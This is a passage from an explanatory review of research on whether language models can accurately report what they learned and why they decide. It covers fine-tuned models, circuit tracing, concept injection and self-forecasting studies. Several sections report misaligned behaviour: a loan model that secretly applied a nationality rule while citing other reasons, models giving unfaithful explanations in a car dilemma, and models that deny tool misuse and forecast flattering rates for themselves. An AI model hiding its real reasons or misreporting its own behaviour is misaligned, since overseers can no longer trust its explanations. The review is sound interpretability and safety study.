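The scores are also hard to interpret. Few dishes call for all five ingredients, so even a model with perfect knowledge of its ban would average less than five. The original model had no ban, so its score of 0.48 can't measure knowledge of one. When told it had been trained to avoid some ingredients, it may have named butter and sugar because many people avoid them.

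Agarwal concludes that the model fails specifically at listing what is banned when asked, because it did well at another kind of self-report. When asked which ingredients it would personally use, the model was right 87.8% of the time about whether each of the five would appear in its recipe. A predictor that ignored the dish and always gave the more common outcome for each ingredient would have scored 77.4%. The best classifier trained on the model's activations scored 83.8%, possibly in part by recognizing the cuisine, since a Scandinavian salmon dish wouldn't contain soy sauce anyway.

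But the 87.8% can't apply to the models in the table. The model avoided garlic in only 19% of the recipes used for this comparison. A model that leaves out all five ingredients in 90% of dishes must leave out garlic in at least 90%, so the recipes must have come from a different model, or from a prompt under which the ban mostly failed. This question also has the opposite flaw from the first. Even a model that obeyed the ban would only be performing the trained behavior by listing ingredients without garlic, as someone trained on Reber's grammar would be by judging whether MX is legal.

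A fairer test would let the model answer without writing the suppressed words, for example by choosing the letter for "I leave out garlic" or "I leave out onions," and would put the same question to the original model for comparison. Agarwal supplemented the 900 training recipes with 20 examples of the model naming all five ingredients. The average number listed stayed at 0.16, but the share of dishes for which the model named at least one, when told it had been trained to avoid some, rose from 19% to 43%. How much of its ban a model appears able to report depends heavily on how the question is asked.

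### Loan decisions that never mention nationality

The preliminary study *Do models say what they learn?* examines the explanations a model gives while it is deciding. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to assess loan applications. The model had to write out its reasoning before recommending approval or rejection, and it was rewarded for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. Within about 150 training steps, it was following this rule, and it did so on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

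The fine-tuned model never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, about as often as before training, but usually just in a summary of the application. One application came from a 65-year-old administrator who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model wrote that this deficit was too small to be a major concern when the application listed him as Canadian, but that the same deficit put him at high risk of default when it listed him as American.

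To test whether these reasons affected the recommendation, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application and left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, although the rule now required the opposite. When the researchers kept only the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, about 37% stayed the same. Nationality therefore affected what the model wrote about the deficit, and what it wrote affected its recommendation. Like the stocking shoppers, the model gave reasons that left out the original cause.

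The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning couldn't reward the model for citing nationality because the model never did so, perhaps because chatbots learn to avoid openly discriminating. They therefore tested more acceptable criteria, such as education and occupation. The model's recommendations changed greatly to fit nearly all of these criteria, but the rate at which it cited them changed only modestly. These results are less certain because they depend on another model's judgment of whether a response really used the criterion.

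The study shows only what the model volunteered. Nobody asked it in a new conversation whether Canadians and Americans had an equal chance of a loan, so the study doesn't show what it could have reported. Plunkett and colleagues also distinguish a model's ability to report an influence from its tendency to mention one unprompted. By the sensitivity criterion, the loan model's failure to mention its rule is weak evidence that it could not have named it.

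### Behaviors without a ready name

The clearest successes involve behaviors that English already has words for, such as "risky" and "insecure." We should expect this if fine-tuning works by strengthening a concept the model already has. A reader commenting on the loan study similarly suggested that a model probably has an internal signal for unsafe code that training can switch on permanently, but no equally simple one for favoring Canadians.

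However, a model can have a word for its new behavior and still fail to describe it. "Garlic" and "nationality" are ordinary words, and the models trained on security and legal advice were shown the word "misaligned" but chose the other description.

Models also seem able to describe behavior that no single word names. Plunkett and colleagues' models could partly report combinations such as caring a lot about light, disliking high ceilings and hardly noticing noise. The question named the five attributes, so the models only had to supply numbers. Wang and colleagues gave less help when they trained Gemma on inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, such as one that turned *x* into 3*x* + 2. The model could often identify the function afterward when trained with an adapter in a single early layer, but almost never when trained with adapters in every layer. However, such functions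 have a standard mathematical notation, which the model had seen many times in pre-training.

A harder test would use a rule that takes a sentence to state and that people rarely discuss, such as choosing the option with an odd number of words. Researchers could train one model on this rule and another on a rule about risk until both followed their rules equally well, then ask each model how it chooses.

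## Measurements of what happens inside the model

Counting a model's choices can show whether it follows the rule it states, but not how it arrives at those choices, because very different computations can produce the same ones. To check a model's explanation of how it chooses, researchers have to measure the activations inside the network, change some of them, and see what happens to the output.

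### One sum, traced step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the measurements that showed Claude's account of carrying the 1 was mistaken. A single unit in a network is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million units called features. Each feature is active only occasionally, and many respond to something a person can recognize, such as numbers ending in 9. To see what the addition features respond to, the researchers plotted each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

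For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer without needing to carry.

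When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They also traced the answer in that conversation, in case Claude used a different method there, and found the same features.

Claude's explanation is partly right. The network does combine the 6 and the 9, using something like the addition table many people memorize. But nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying the 1 or adding a column of tens.

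This mistake would be hard to catch just by changing the numbers in the question. Both methods give the same answer when they work, so the school method correctly predicts what Claude will say if 59 becomes 58. Their errors could also look alike. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a model whose rough estimate came out at 88 instead of 92. A researcher would have to collect many wrong answers and look for sums that were ten too high, which forgetting to carry can't produce.

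The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Claude had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests.

The tracing method leaves a lot out. The stand-in, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes in more detail, only approximates the original network. The researchers fill the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret, and they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, without explaining how those patterns arise. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they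 say even those accounts capture a small fraction of what the model does. The model could therefore do some carrying in the parts they didn't trace, but the paths they found are enough to produce 95, so there is no reason to assume that it does any.

### Whether a model explains its features better than another model does

Li and colleagues trained models to describe what happens inside a network, instead of tracing each computation by hand. They left Meta's Llama 3.1 8B unchanged and trained a copy of it, along with several other models, to explain the original's features, which are directions in its activations. The researchers inserted each feature into the explainer's input, where a word would normally go, and asked what kinds of text activate it. For a feature that is active on "Tokyo," "NYC" and "Paris," a good answer is "city names."

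To score a description, another model used it to predict how active the feature would be on each token of a text. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100. The last column shows the explainers' scores on complete sets of activations from ordinary text, which they had not seen in training.

| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Complete activations |
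|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a translation step trained in advance | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 36.4 | 43.3 |

The trained copy did better than Qwen and usually better than a Llama model about nine times its size. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But the earlier Llama, a different model, did just as well. The large Llama also improved greatly when the researchers first trained it to translate the small model's activations into its own. The advantage seems to come from having similar representations, not from being the same model. The researchers also gave the explainer the feature, so it didn't have to find it in its own computation.

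In another task, Li and colleagues copied activations from a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of" into the model while it processed "Paris is the capital of". The explainer model had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama's predictions about Qwen. Llama's predictions about itself were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for Qwen's predictions about Llama. Without training, the models scored 5.0% and 3.2% on themselves.

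These clear leads don't come mainly from reading the activations. When the researchers withheld the copied activations from the explainer, Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2%. Each model kept at least half of its lead, even though its rival had received the activations. A trained copy may be good at guessing the original's answers because it would give similar ones.

The third task was to predict how removing a hint would change a model's answer to an exam question. Qwen was right about itself 62.7% of the time and about Llama 33.1% of the time. Llama was right about itself only 18.2% of the time and about Qwen 14.6%. Li and colleagues point out that each model explained itself better than it explained the other. But Llama showed no privileged access here, since Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself.

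### Adding a concept and asking whether the model notices

In concept injection, researchers also know the right answer but don't show it to the model. They change the model's activations while it is running and ask it what it notices.

To make a vector for "bread," for example, the researchers record the activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread." They then add this vector, at a chosen strength, to the activations in one layer.

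*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* used a prompt explaining that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asking the model whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

Claude's report that it detected an injected thought is more impressive than its naming of the concept, because adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question is. Nothing about bread suggests the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought," and Claude gave that answer before it had written anything from which it could infer the concept. The vectors didn't increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they hadn't just made it more agreeable.

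Other researchers have run versions of this experiment on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model a blank gray image and asked both what it saw and whether it detected a thought. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a concept at one of ten labeled positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model which it was. The study scored only the first token of the answer, and guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time.

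| Model | What counted as success | Success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Noticing and naming the concept | About 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, text only | Noticing an injection | 39% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, with a gray image | Noticing and naming the concept | 35% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Choosing the right position | 66% | 12% |
| Qwen3 4B | Choosing the right position | 54% | 11% |
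| Llama 3.1 8B | Choosing the right position | 44% | 37% |

These rates are close to a best case, because the researchers chose the layers and strengths that worked best. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials.

The reports are also fragile. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the gray image with a picture of an unrelated object, Gemma's success rate fell from 35% to 3%. When they asked about the injected thought before asking about the image, the rate fell to zero. With different wording, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures even though nobody had injected one. For example, it reported the thought "temptation" when shown an apple.

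### How an added concept can lead to a "yes"

Macar and colleagues propose a two-stage mechanism. In later layers of Gemma, some features, called gates, promote the answer "No" by default. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond to changes in a particular direction. An injected concept activates some of these carriers, which suppress the gates so that the model can answer "Yes."

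When the researchers reset the main gates to the values they have without an injection, the share of injections the model detected fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. When they began the model's answer with "Yes," resetting the gates had much less effect on whether it could name the injected concept. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore seem to depend on largely different parts of the network.

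The gates and carriers come from a stand-in network similar to the one Lindsey and colleagues used, so they are also approximations. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the models' own attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They also found components with different roles. One group of heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it chose.

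Nobody seems to have trained these models to notice injections. After pre-training alone, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested saved copies of an OLMo model from each stage of its training. The model could tell whether there was an injection only after preference training, which uses pairs of replies to teach a model to favor the better one. Training on any single subject area in the preference data produced some of this ability. A limited ability to report on internal states can therefore be a by-product of training for something else.

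Training may also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, Gemma detected 63.8% of relatively weak injections instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model's middle layers showed clear signs of an injection even when the model answered that it had not detected one. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection in AI might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. By the sensitivity criterion, a model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to report.

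Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism behind Claude's statements about what it knows. Claude didn't recognize the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it replied that it couldn't say. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Changing these features can make Claude act as if it knows something it doesn't, so its statements depend on an internal signal. But that signal seems to track whether the name is familiar rather than whether Claude knows the answer. In one case, Claude recognized a researcher's name and credited that person with a paper other people had written. Singh and colleagues note that people's judgments about their own memory can also rely on familiarity.

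### Noticing a thought or noticing that something is odd

In the original experiment, the statements "someone changed my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections too. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

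*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect an anomaly but can't reliably identify it, and tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple." In Llama 3.1 8B, even the detection may not be real. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that injections made this model just as inclined to answer "yes" to factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

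Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of that change into words. Their task also avoids the bias toward "yes," since the model has to choose a position. They seem right about dependence, but a report that depends only on something being unusual conveys very little about the state that caused it.

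### A report that comes from the text

A model's report of its temperature, or randomness setting, can look introspective without any direct route from the setting to the report. The network gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the sampling program then turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The program divides the scores by the temperature after the network has computed them, so the temperature can't affect the network until the chosen token is fed back as input. Any information the model has about its temperature must therefore come from the text in its input. This is why the models that Song and colleagues tested could be misled by a request for a "crazy" sentence.

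*In-Context Neurofeedback* uses this example to argue for a strict definition of privileged access: the model's internal states must contain the information, and an observer with all of the model's input and output text must be unable to recover it. Concept injection meets this standard when the model first answers, because the text up to that point is the same with or without the injection.

In principle, a model could still judge its temperature better than an outsider by checking whether it had considered its words likely. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes something similar. The experimenter wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread," into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when the experimenter added a vector representing "bread" to the activations before that word, Claude more often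 accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word didn't have this effect.

Claude's answer therefore depended on its internal state before the word appeared, not just on the text. But the reasons it gave were invented, like those of participants in the choice-blindness experiment who explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. So a model's answer can draw on an internal record of what it was about to say even when its explanation of why is made up.

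### From noticing a state to explaining a skill

Concept injection shows that information about an internal state can reach a model's report without passing through its text, which removes one reason to think models could never explain what they have learned. But the ability to notice an injection may be of little use for explaining a skill. An injected concept stands out because it doesn't belong in the conversation. The features that let Claude add 36 and 59 are normally active during addition, so a mechanism that responds to anomalies would not respond to them.

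Naming an injected concept is more relevant here than noticing the injection. If fine-tuning on risky choices works largely by adding a constant direction, it resembles a permanent injection, and a model can call itself risk-seeking without noticing the addition. Naming a concept may be enough to explain a habit that one familiar concept can describe. But to explain how it adds, Claude would have to report an estimate near 92, a last digit of 5, and that the two combine to give the answer. In the injection experiments, the model has to give a single word or a position, so they don't test whether it can report how one internal state leads to another.

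Researchers could test whether Claude's explanation of a sum depends on the steps inside the network. They could replace its feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 during the sum, then ask how it got its answer. If Claude mentioned adding two nines, its explanation would depend on that internal step. If it still mentioned 6 and 9, it would probably be relying on the numbers in the question.

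A model can describe its tendencies correctly even if it is wrong about its computation. Claude could correctly say that it nearly always gets two-digit sums right while misdescribing how it adds. Its mistake about carrying the 1 is therefore not a reason to reject the self-descriptions of fine-tuned models. But an accurate self-description doesn't necessarily reveal the computation. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could partly report how heavily they weighted ceiling height or natural light. Those weights summarize the models' choices well, but the network may not compute a weighted sum.

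## Tests of explanations given by released models

People who ask a model for its reasons can usually see only its text, not its activations. Most of them use released models such as Claude or GPT-5.2, and nobody has a list of the rules these models learned in training. Researchers therefore can't check an explanation against a known rule, as they can when they have trained the rule into the model. But they can introduce a known influence on the model's answer and see whether the model mentions it, or check whether the model's description of itself matches its behavior on other questions.

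### Planted hints

The older method is to put a cue in the prompt that may change the model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts in 2023, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but their written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

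Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 newer or smaller reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, with DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did.

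A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out much of the longer reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages are rough because they depend on a judgment about what counts as an acknowledgment. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

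As with the loan model, the tests measure only what a model reports without being asked. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model could evidently report hints, but whether it did depended on the kind of hint.

Newer models are also harder to mislead with hints, so there are fewer cases to study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the "vanishing signal problem" and proposes a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model.

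### Whether an explanation helps predict the next decision

If an explanation names what a decision depended on, it should help a reader predict the model's decisions in similar cases. The researchers tested this on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, decides that he has heart disease, and explains why. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features, such as age. A second model, the predictor, reads both descriptions and the decision about the first patient. It then predicts the original model's decision about the second patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers compare both predictions with the original model's actual decision.

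The researchers used 7,000 such pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, and the other four concerned employees who quit, personal income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five predictors made the guesses, and the researchers averaged their accuracy.

An improvement of ten points means more when accuracy starts at 85% than when it starts at 50%, because there is less room to improve. The researchers therefore divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible and called the result normalized simulatability gain:

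gain = (*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without)

Here *A*with is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation and *A*without is their accuracy without it. The gain is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations eliminated. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so the gain was 0.0955/0.2750, or about 35%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations lowered accuracy.

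| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. The highest gain came from Gemma 3 4B, a very small model by current standards.

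Some of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict that a changed question would get a changed answer. When the decision stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Better predictors made this mistake less often and gained less from the explanations. The published accuracies imply gains of about 23% to 24% for the two strongest predictors, compared with 33% to 36% for the other three.

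An explanation can also help a reader predict a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them. Claude's mistaken account of carrying the 1, for example, would do very well on a test like this. The gain therefore measures whether an explanation correctly identifies the input features that matter, but gives little evidence of whether it correctly describes the steps inside the network.

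### Explanations that mislead every reader

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and in 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. These figures may include cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway, so they don't measure how often the explanation caused the mistake.

GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that going straight would kill the women, GPT-5.2 swerved. Its decision evidently depended on sex, although the principle it gave was plausible. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

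Explanations of moral dilemmas helped least, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning a reader would have done better without its explanations.

In the income dataset, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the changed feature was race, sex or age than when it was something else. In the breast cancer dataset, they were 1.83 times as likely to mislead when the changed feature was radiation therapy. Most of the misleading explanations therefore look more like failures to describe a complicated judgment than attempts to hide the influence of sensitive characteristics.

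### Explanations borrowed from other models

A good explanation of why patients like this one have heart disease might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. They used the top three models in each family and excluded predictors related to the models involved.

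| Family making the decisions | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were better than those borrowed from other models, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access. But borrowed explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the explanations' usefulness came from knowledge that other models shared. With baseline accuracies near 72%, the advantage of using a model's own explanations is about one extra correct prediction per hundred.

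One example shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The models then disagreed about a second employee, who had more education and more years at the company. All five predictors guessed GPT-5.2's answer about the second employee correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from Claude's.

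GPT-5.2's explanation was specific to GPT-5.2, but the model may not have needed to observe its own decision-making to write it. A general belief that new employees tend to quit could have produced both the decision and the explanation.

Models that reason before answering could also have drawn on reasoning that the other model hadn't seen. This can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma models don't write such reasoning and still had one, though it was the smallest. A comparison with near-identical models, like the one Song and colleagues used for grammar, would help show how much of the advantage comes from differences in training.

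### Asking models to forecast their own behavior

Blandfort and Pawar asked models what they would do, rather than why they had done something, and reached a much more negative conclusion. They tested six small or medium-sized models, and also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

Their nine evaluations measured demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, lying under pressure, misusing tools, two behaviors of an airline service agent, and harmful acts such as blackmail. Each evaluation had several conditions. In the test of giving in, the conditions were academic subjects. A model might, for example, abandon 10% of its correct answers in history and 40% in physics. The researchers asked the models questions such as "Out of 100 situations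 like this, in how many would you change your answer?" and correlated the forecasts with the measured rates across conditions.

The correlation averaged only 0.04 when the models had just a description of the situation, partly because they often gave the same answer for every condition. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted a 0% rate of giving in for every subject. Blandfort and Pawar score a constant forecast as zero, since it doesn't show which conditions are riskier.

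The researchers then showed the models the exact test questions. For comparison, they asked each model about "capable AI agents in general" and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behavior.

| Source of the forecast | From a description | From the exact questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Same model asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
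| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

This comparison follows the same reasoning as Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with human observers. The models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the range of chance, so it doesn't show that the general question gets more accurate answers.

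The 0.35 in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging many answers removes some of their noise. Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer comparison by checking each model's answers against the behavior of every model. A model's answers correlated 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior.

Giving a model a record of its own behavior didn't help it predict that behavior any better than the same record helped a different model. When a model saw its measured rates for some conditions and forecast the rest, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 made the forecast from the same record.

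### Whether there was anything distinctive to know

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a correct answer about one would then be a correct answer about all. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in each model's behavior was specific to it:

specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation possible given measurement noise. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, about 56% of the variation is specific to the model. The estimate was about 4% for factual knowledge, where models do poorly on the same subjects, but up to about 97% for violations of the airline's policy.

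The airline evaluations are therefore a better test of self-knowledge. In them, the models predicted better when the question was about themselves, with correlations of 0.11 for policy violations and 0.22 for handing customers over to a human, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for the general question. But each correlation used only seven conditions per model, and the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted about as well, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so they had to guess how the rest would go.

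Another possibility is that the models knew how they would behave but wouldn't admit it. On the evaluation of tool misuse, every model denied that it would ever misbehave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore tried several other ways of asking. In one, borrowed from opinion surveys, the model gives the number of behaviors on a list that it would show, without identifying them, and the researchers compare its answers for lists with and without the sensitive behavior. This technique gave a correlation of 0.00 on the six smaller models. Slang and a reassurance that models do this all the time produced informative answers about tool misuse from only one model.

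When models were instead asked to choose which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behavior, the correlation from descriptions alone rose from 0.04 to 0.22, so the original low correlation was partly due to a poor question. But the better answers may still come from general knowledge of AI agents.

### A bias in the model's favor

Models consistently forecast better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behavior, their forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, their forecasts for themselves were higher.

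The more flattering forecast was sometimes the more accurate one. From a description alone, models' forecasts of how often they would choose wrong answers to earn points were on average only 2 percentage points too low, while their forecasts for agents in general were 31 percentage points too high. But over all nine evaluations, models' direct forecasts about themselves were 19 percentage points too low. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of flattering answers after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main analyses, which they specified in advance.

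Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation for direct forecasts was 0.02 higher for the three frontier models than for the smaller ones, but the margin of error does not rule out a modest improvement.

### Explaining one decision and forecasting many

The two sets of results concern different tasks, though they seem to conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has a model explain a decision it makes in the same reply, and tests whether the explanation also fits a nearly identical case. Blandfort and Pawar ask a model for a rate across many situations when it has made no decision.

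Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model's activations contain information about its response to a prompt as it responds, but that no single run represents how often it responds that way across situations. They didn't examine any activations. Similarly, a loan officer might explain correctly that she rejected an applicant because of his debts without knowing what percentage of self-employed applicants she rejects. To estimate the percentage, she would need to remember her decisions or imagine many applicants and add up the results. A model in a new conversation has no memories of earlier decisions.

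Two details in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* fit this interpretation. The gain from Qwen3-32B's explanations shrank as the second case differed from the first in more features. The advantage of a model's own explanations was smallest for moral dilemmas, at 0.9 points. Such dilemmas resemble Blandfort and Pawar's questions in that one answer may sound better than another.

The two studies' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. In both, knowledge shared by many models accounts for most of what a model gets right about itself. The small remainder is clearly above zero for explanations and close to zero for forecasts. Researchers could test whether the difference in task explains this gap by using the same loan applications for both tasks. They could ask a model to explain individual decisions and then, in a new conversation, to forecast its approval rates for different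 groups.

The lottery model can report a tendency across many choices, but it is a single strong tendency that was trained in and has a familiar name. Blandfort and Pawar ask about weaker, less uniform tendencies that nobody deliberately trained, such as giving in more often on physics than on history.

### Finding the point where a decision changes

A model could identify blood pressure as a factor in its decision without being able to give the reading that would have changed it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on this second ability. After a model made a prediction, the researchers asked it to write a counterfactual, a changed version of the case for which it would predict the opposite.

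The cases had only two to four features, such as age and education, so the researchers could have each model classify every possible combination, up to 1,936 per dataset, and see exactly where its decisions changed. Suppose a model classifies a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk, but would classify the same patient as low-risk at 120 or below. If the model gives 110 as its counterfactual, the answer is valid but 10 lower than necessary, while 130 is invalid because the model would still classify the patient as high-risk.

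When there was no limit on how much they could change, the models nearly always gave valid counterfactuals, but these were often extreme. When asked what would make it predict that a house cost more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms, 46% of the time. That answer is true but reveals little about how o3 values houses, since nearly any theory of house prices would also put that house above $1.5 million.

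The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work. The table shows how far o3's valid counterfactuals overshot the smallest change, as a share of the greatest distance between any two cases in the dataset, and how often o3 found it.

| Dataset | Overshoot, any change | Overshoot, smallest change | Exact, any change | Exact, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 2% | 4.3% | 26.2% |
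| House prices | 42% | 1% | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 2% | 0% | 17.5% |

The small overshoots are misleading on their own, because only about 40% of o3's counterfactuals were now valid. Across all seven models, validity on the income dataset fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact answer more than 32% of the time on any dataset, and the stronger models had no clear advantage.

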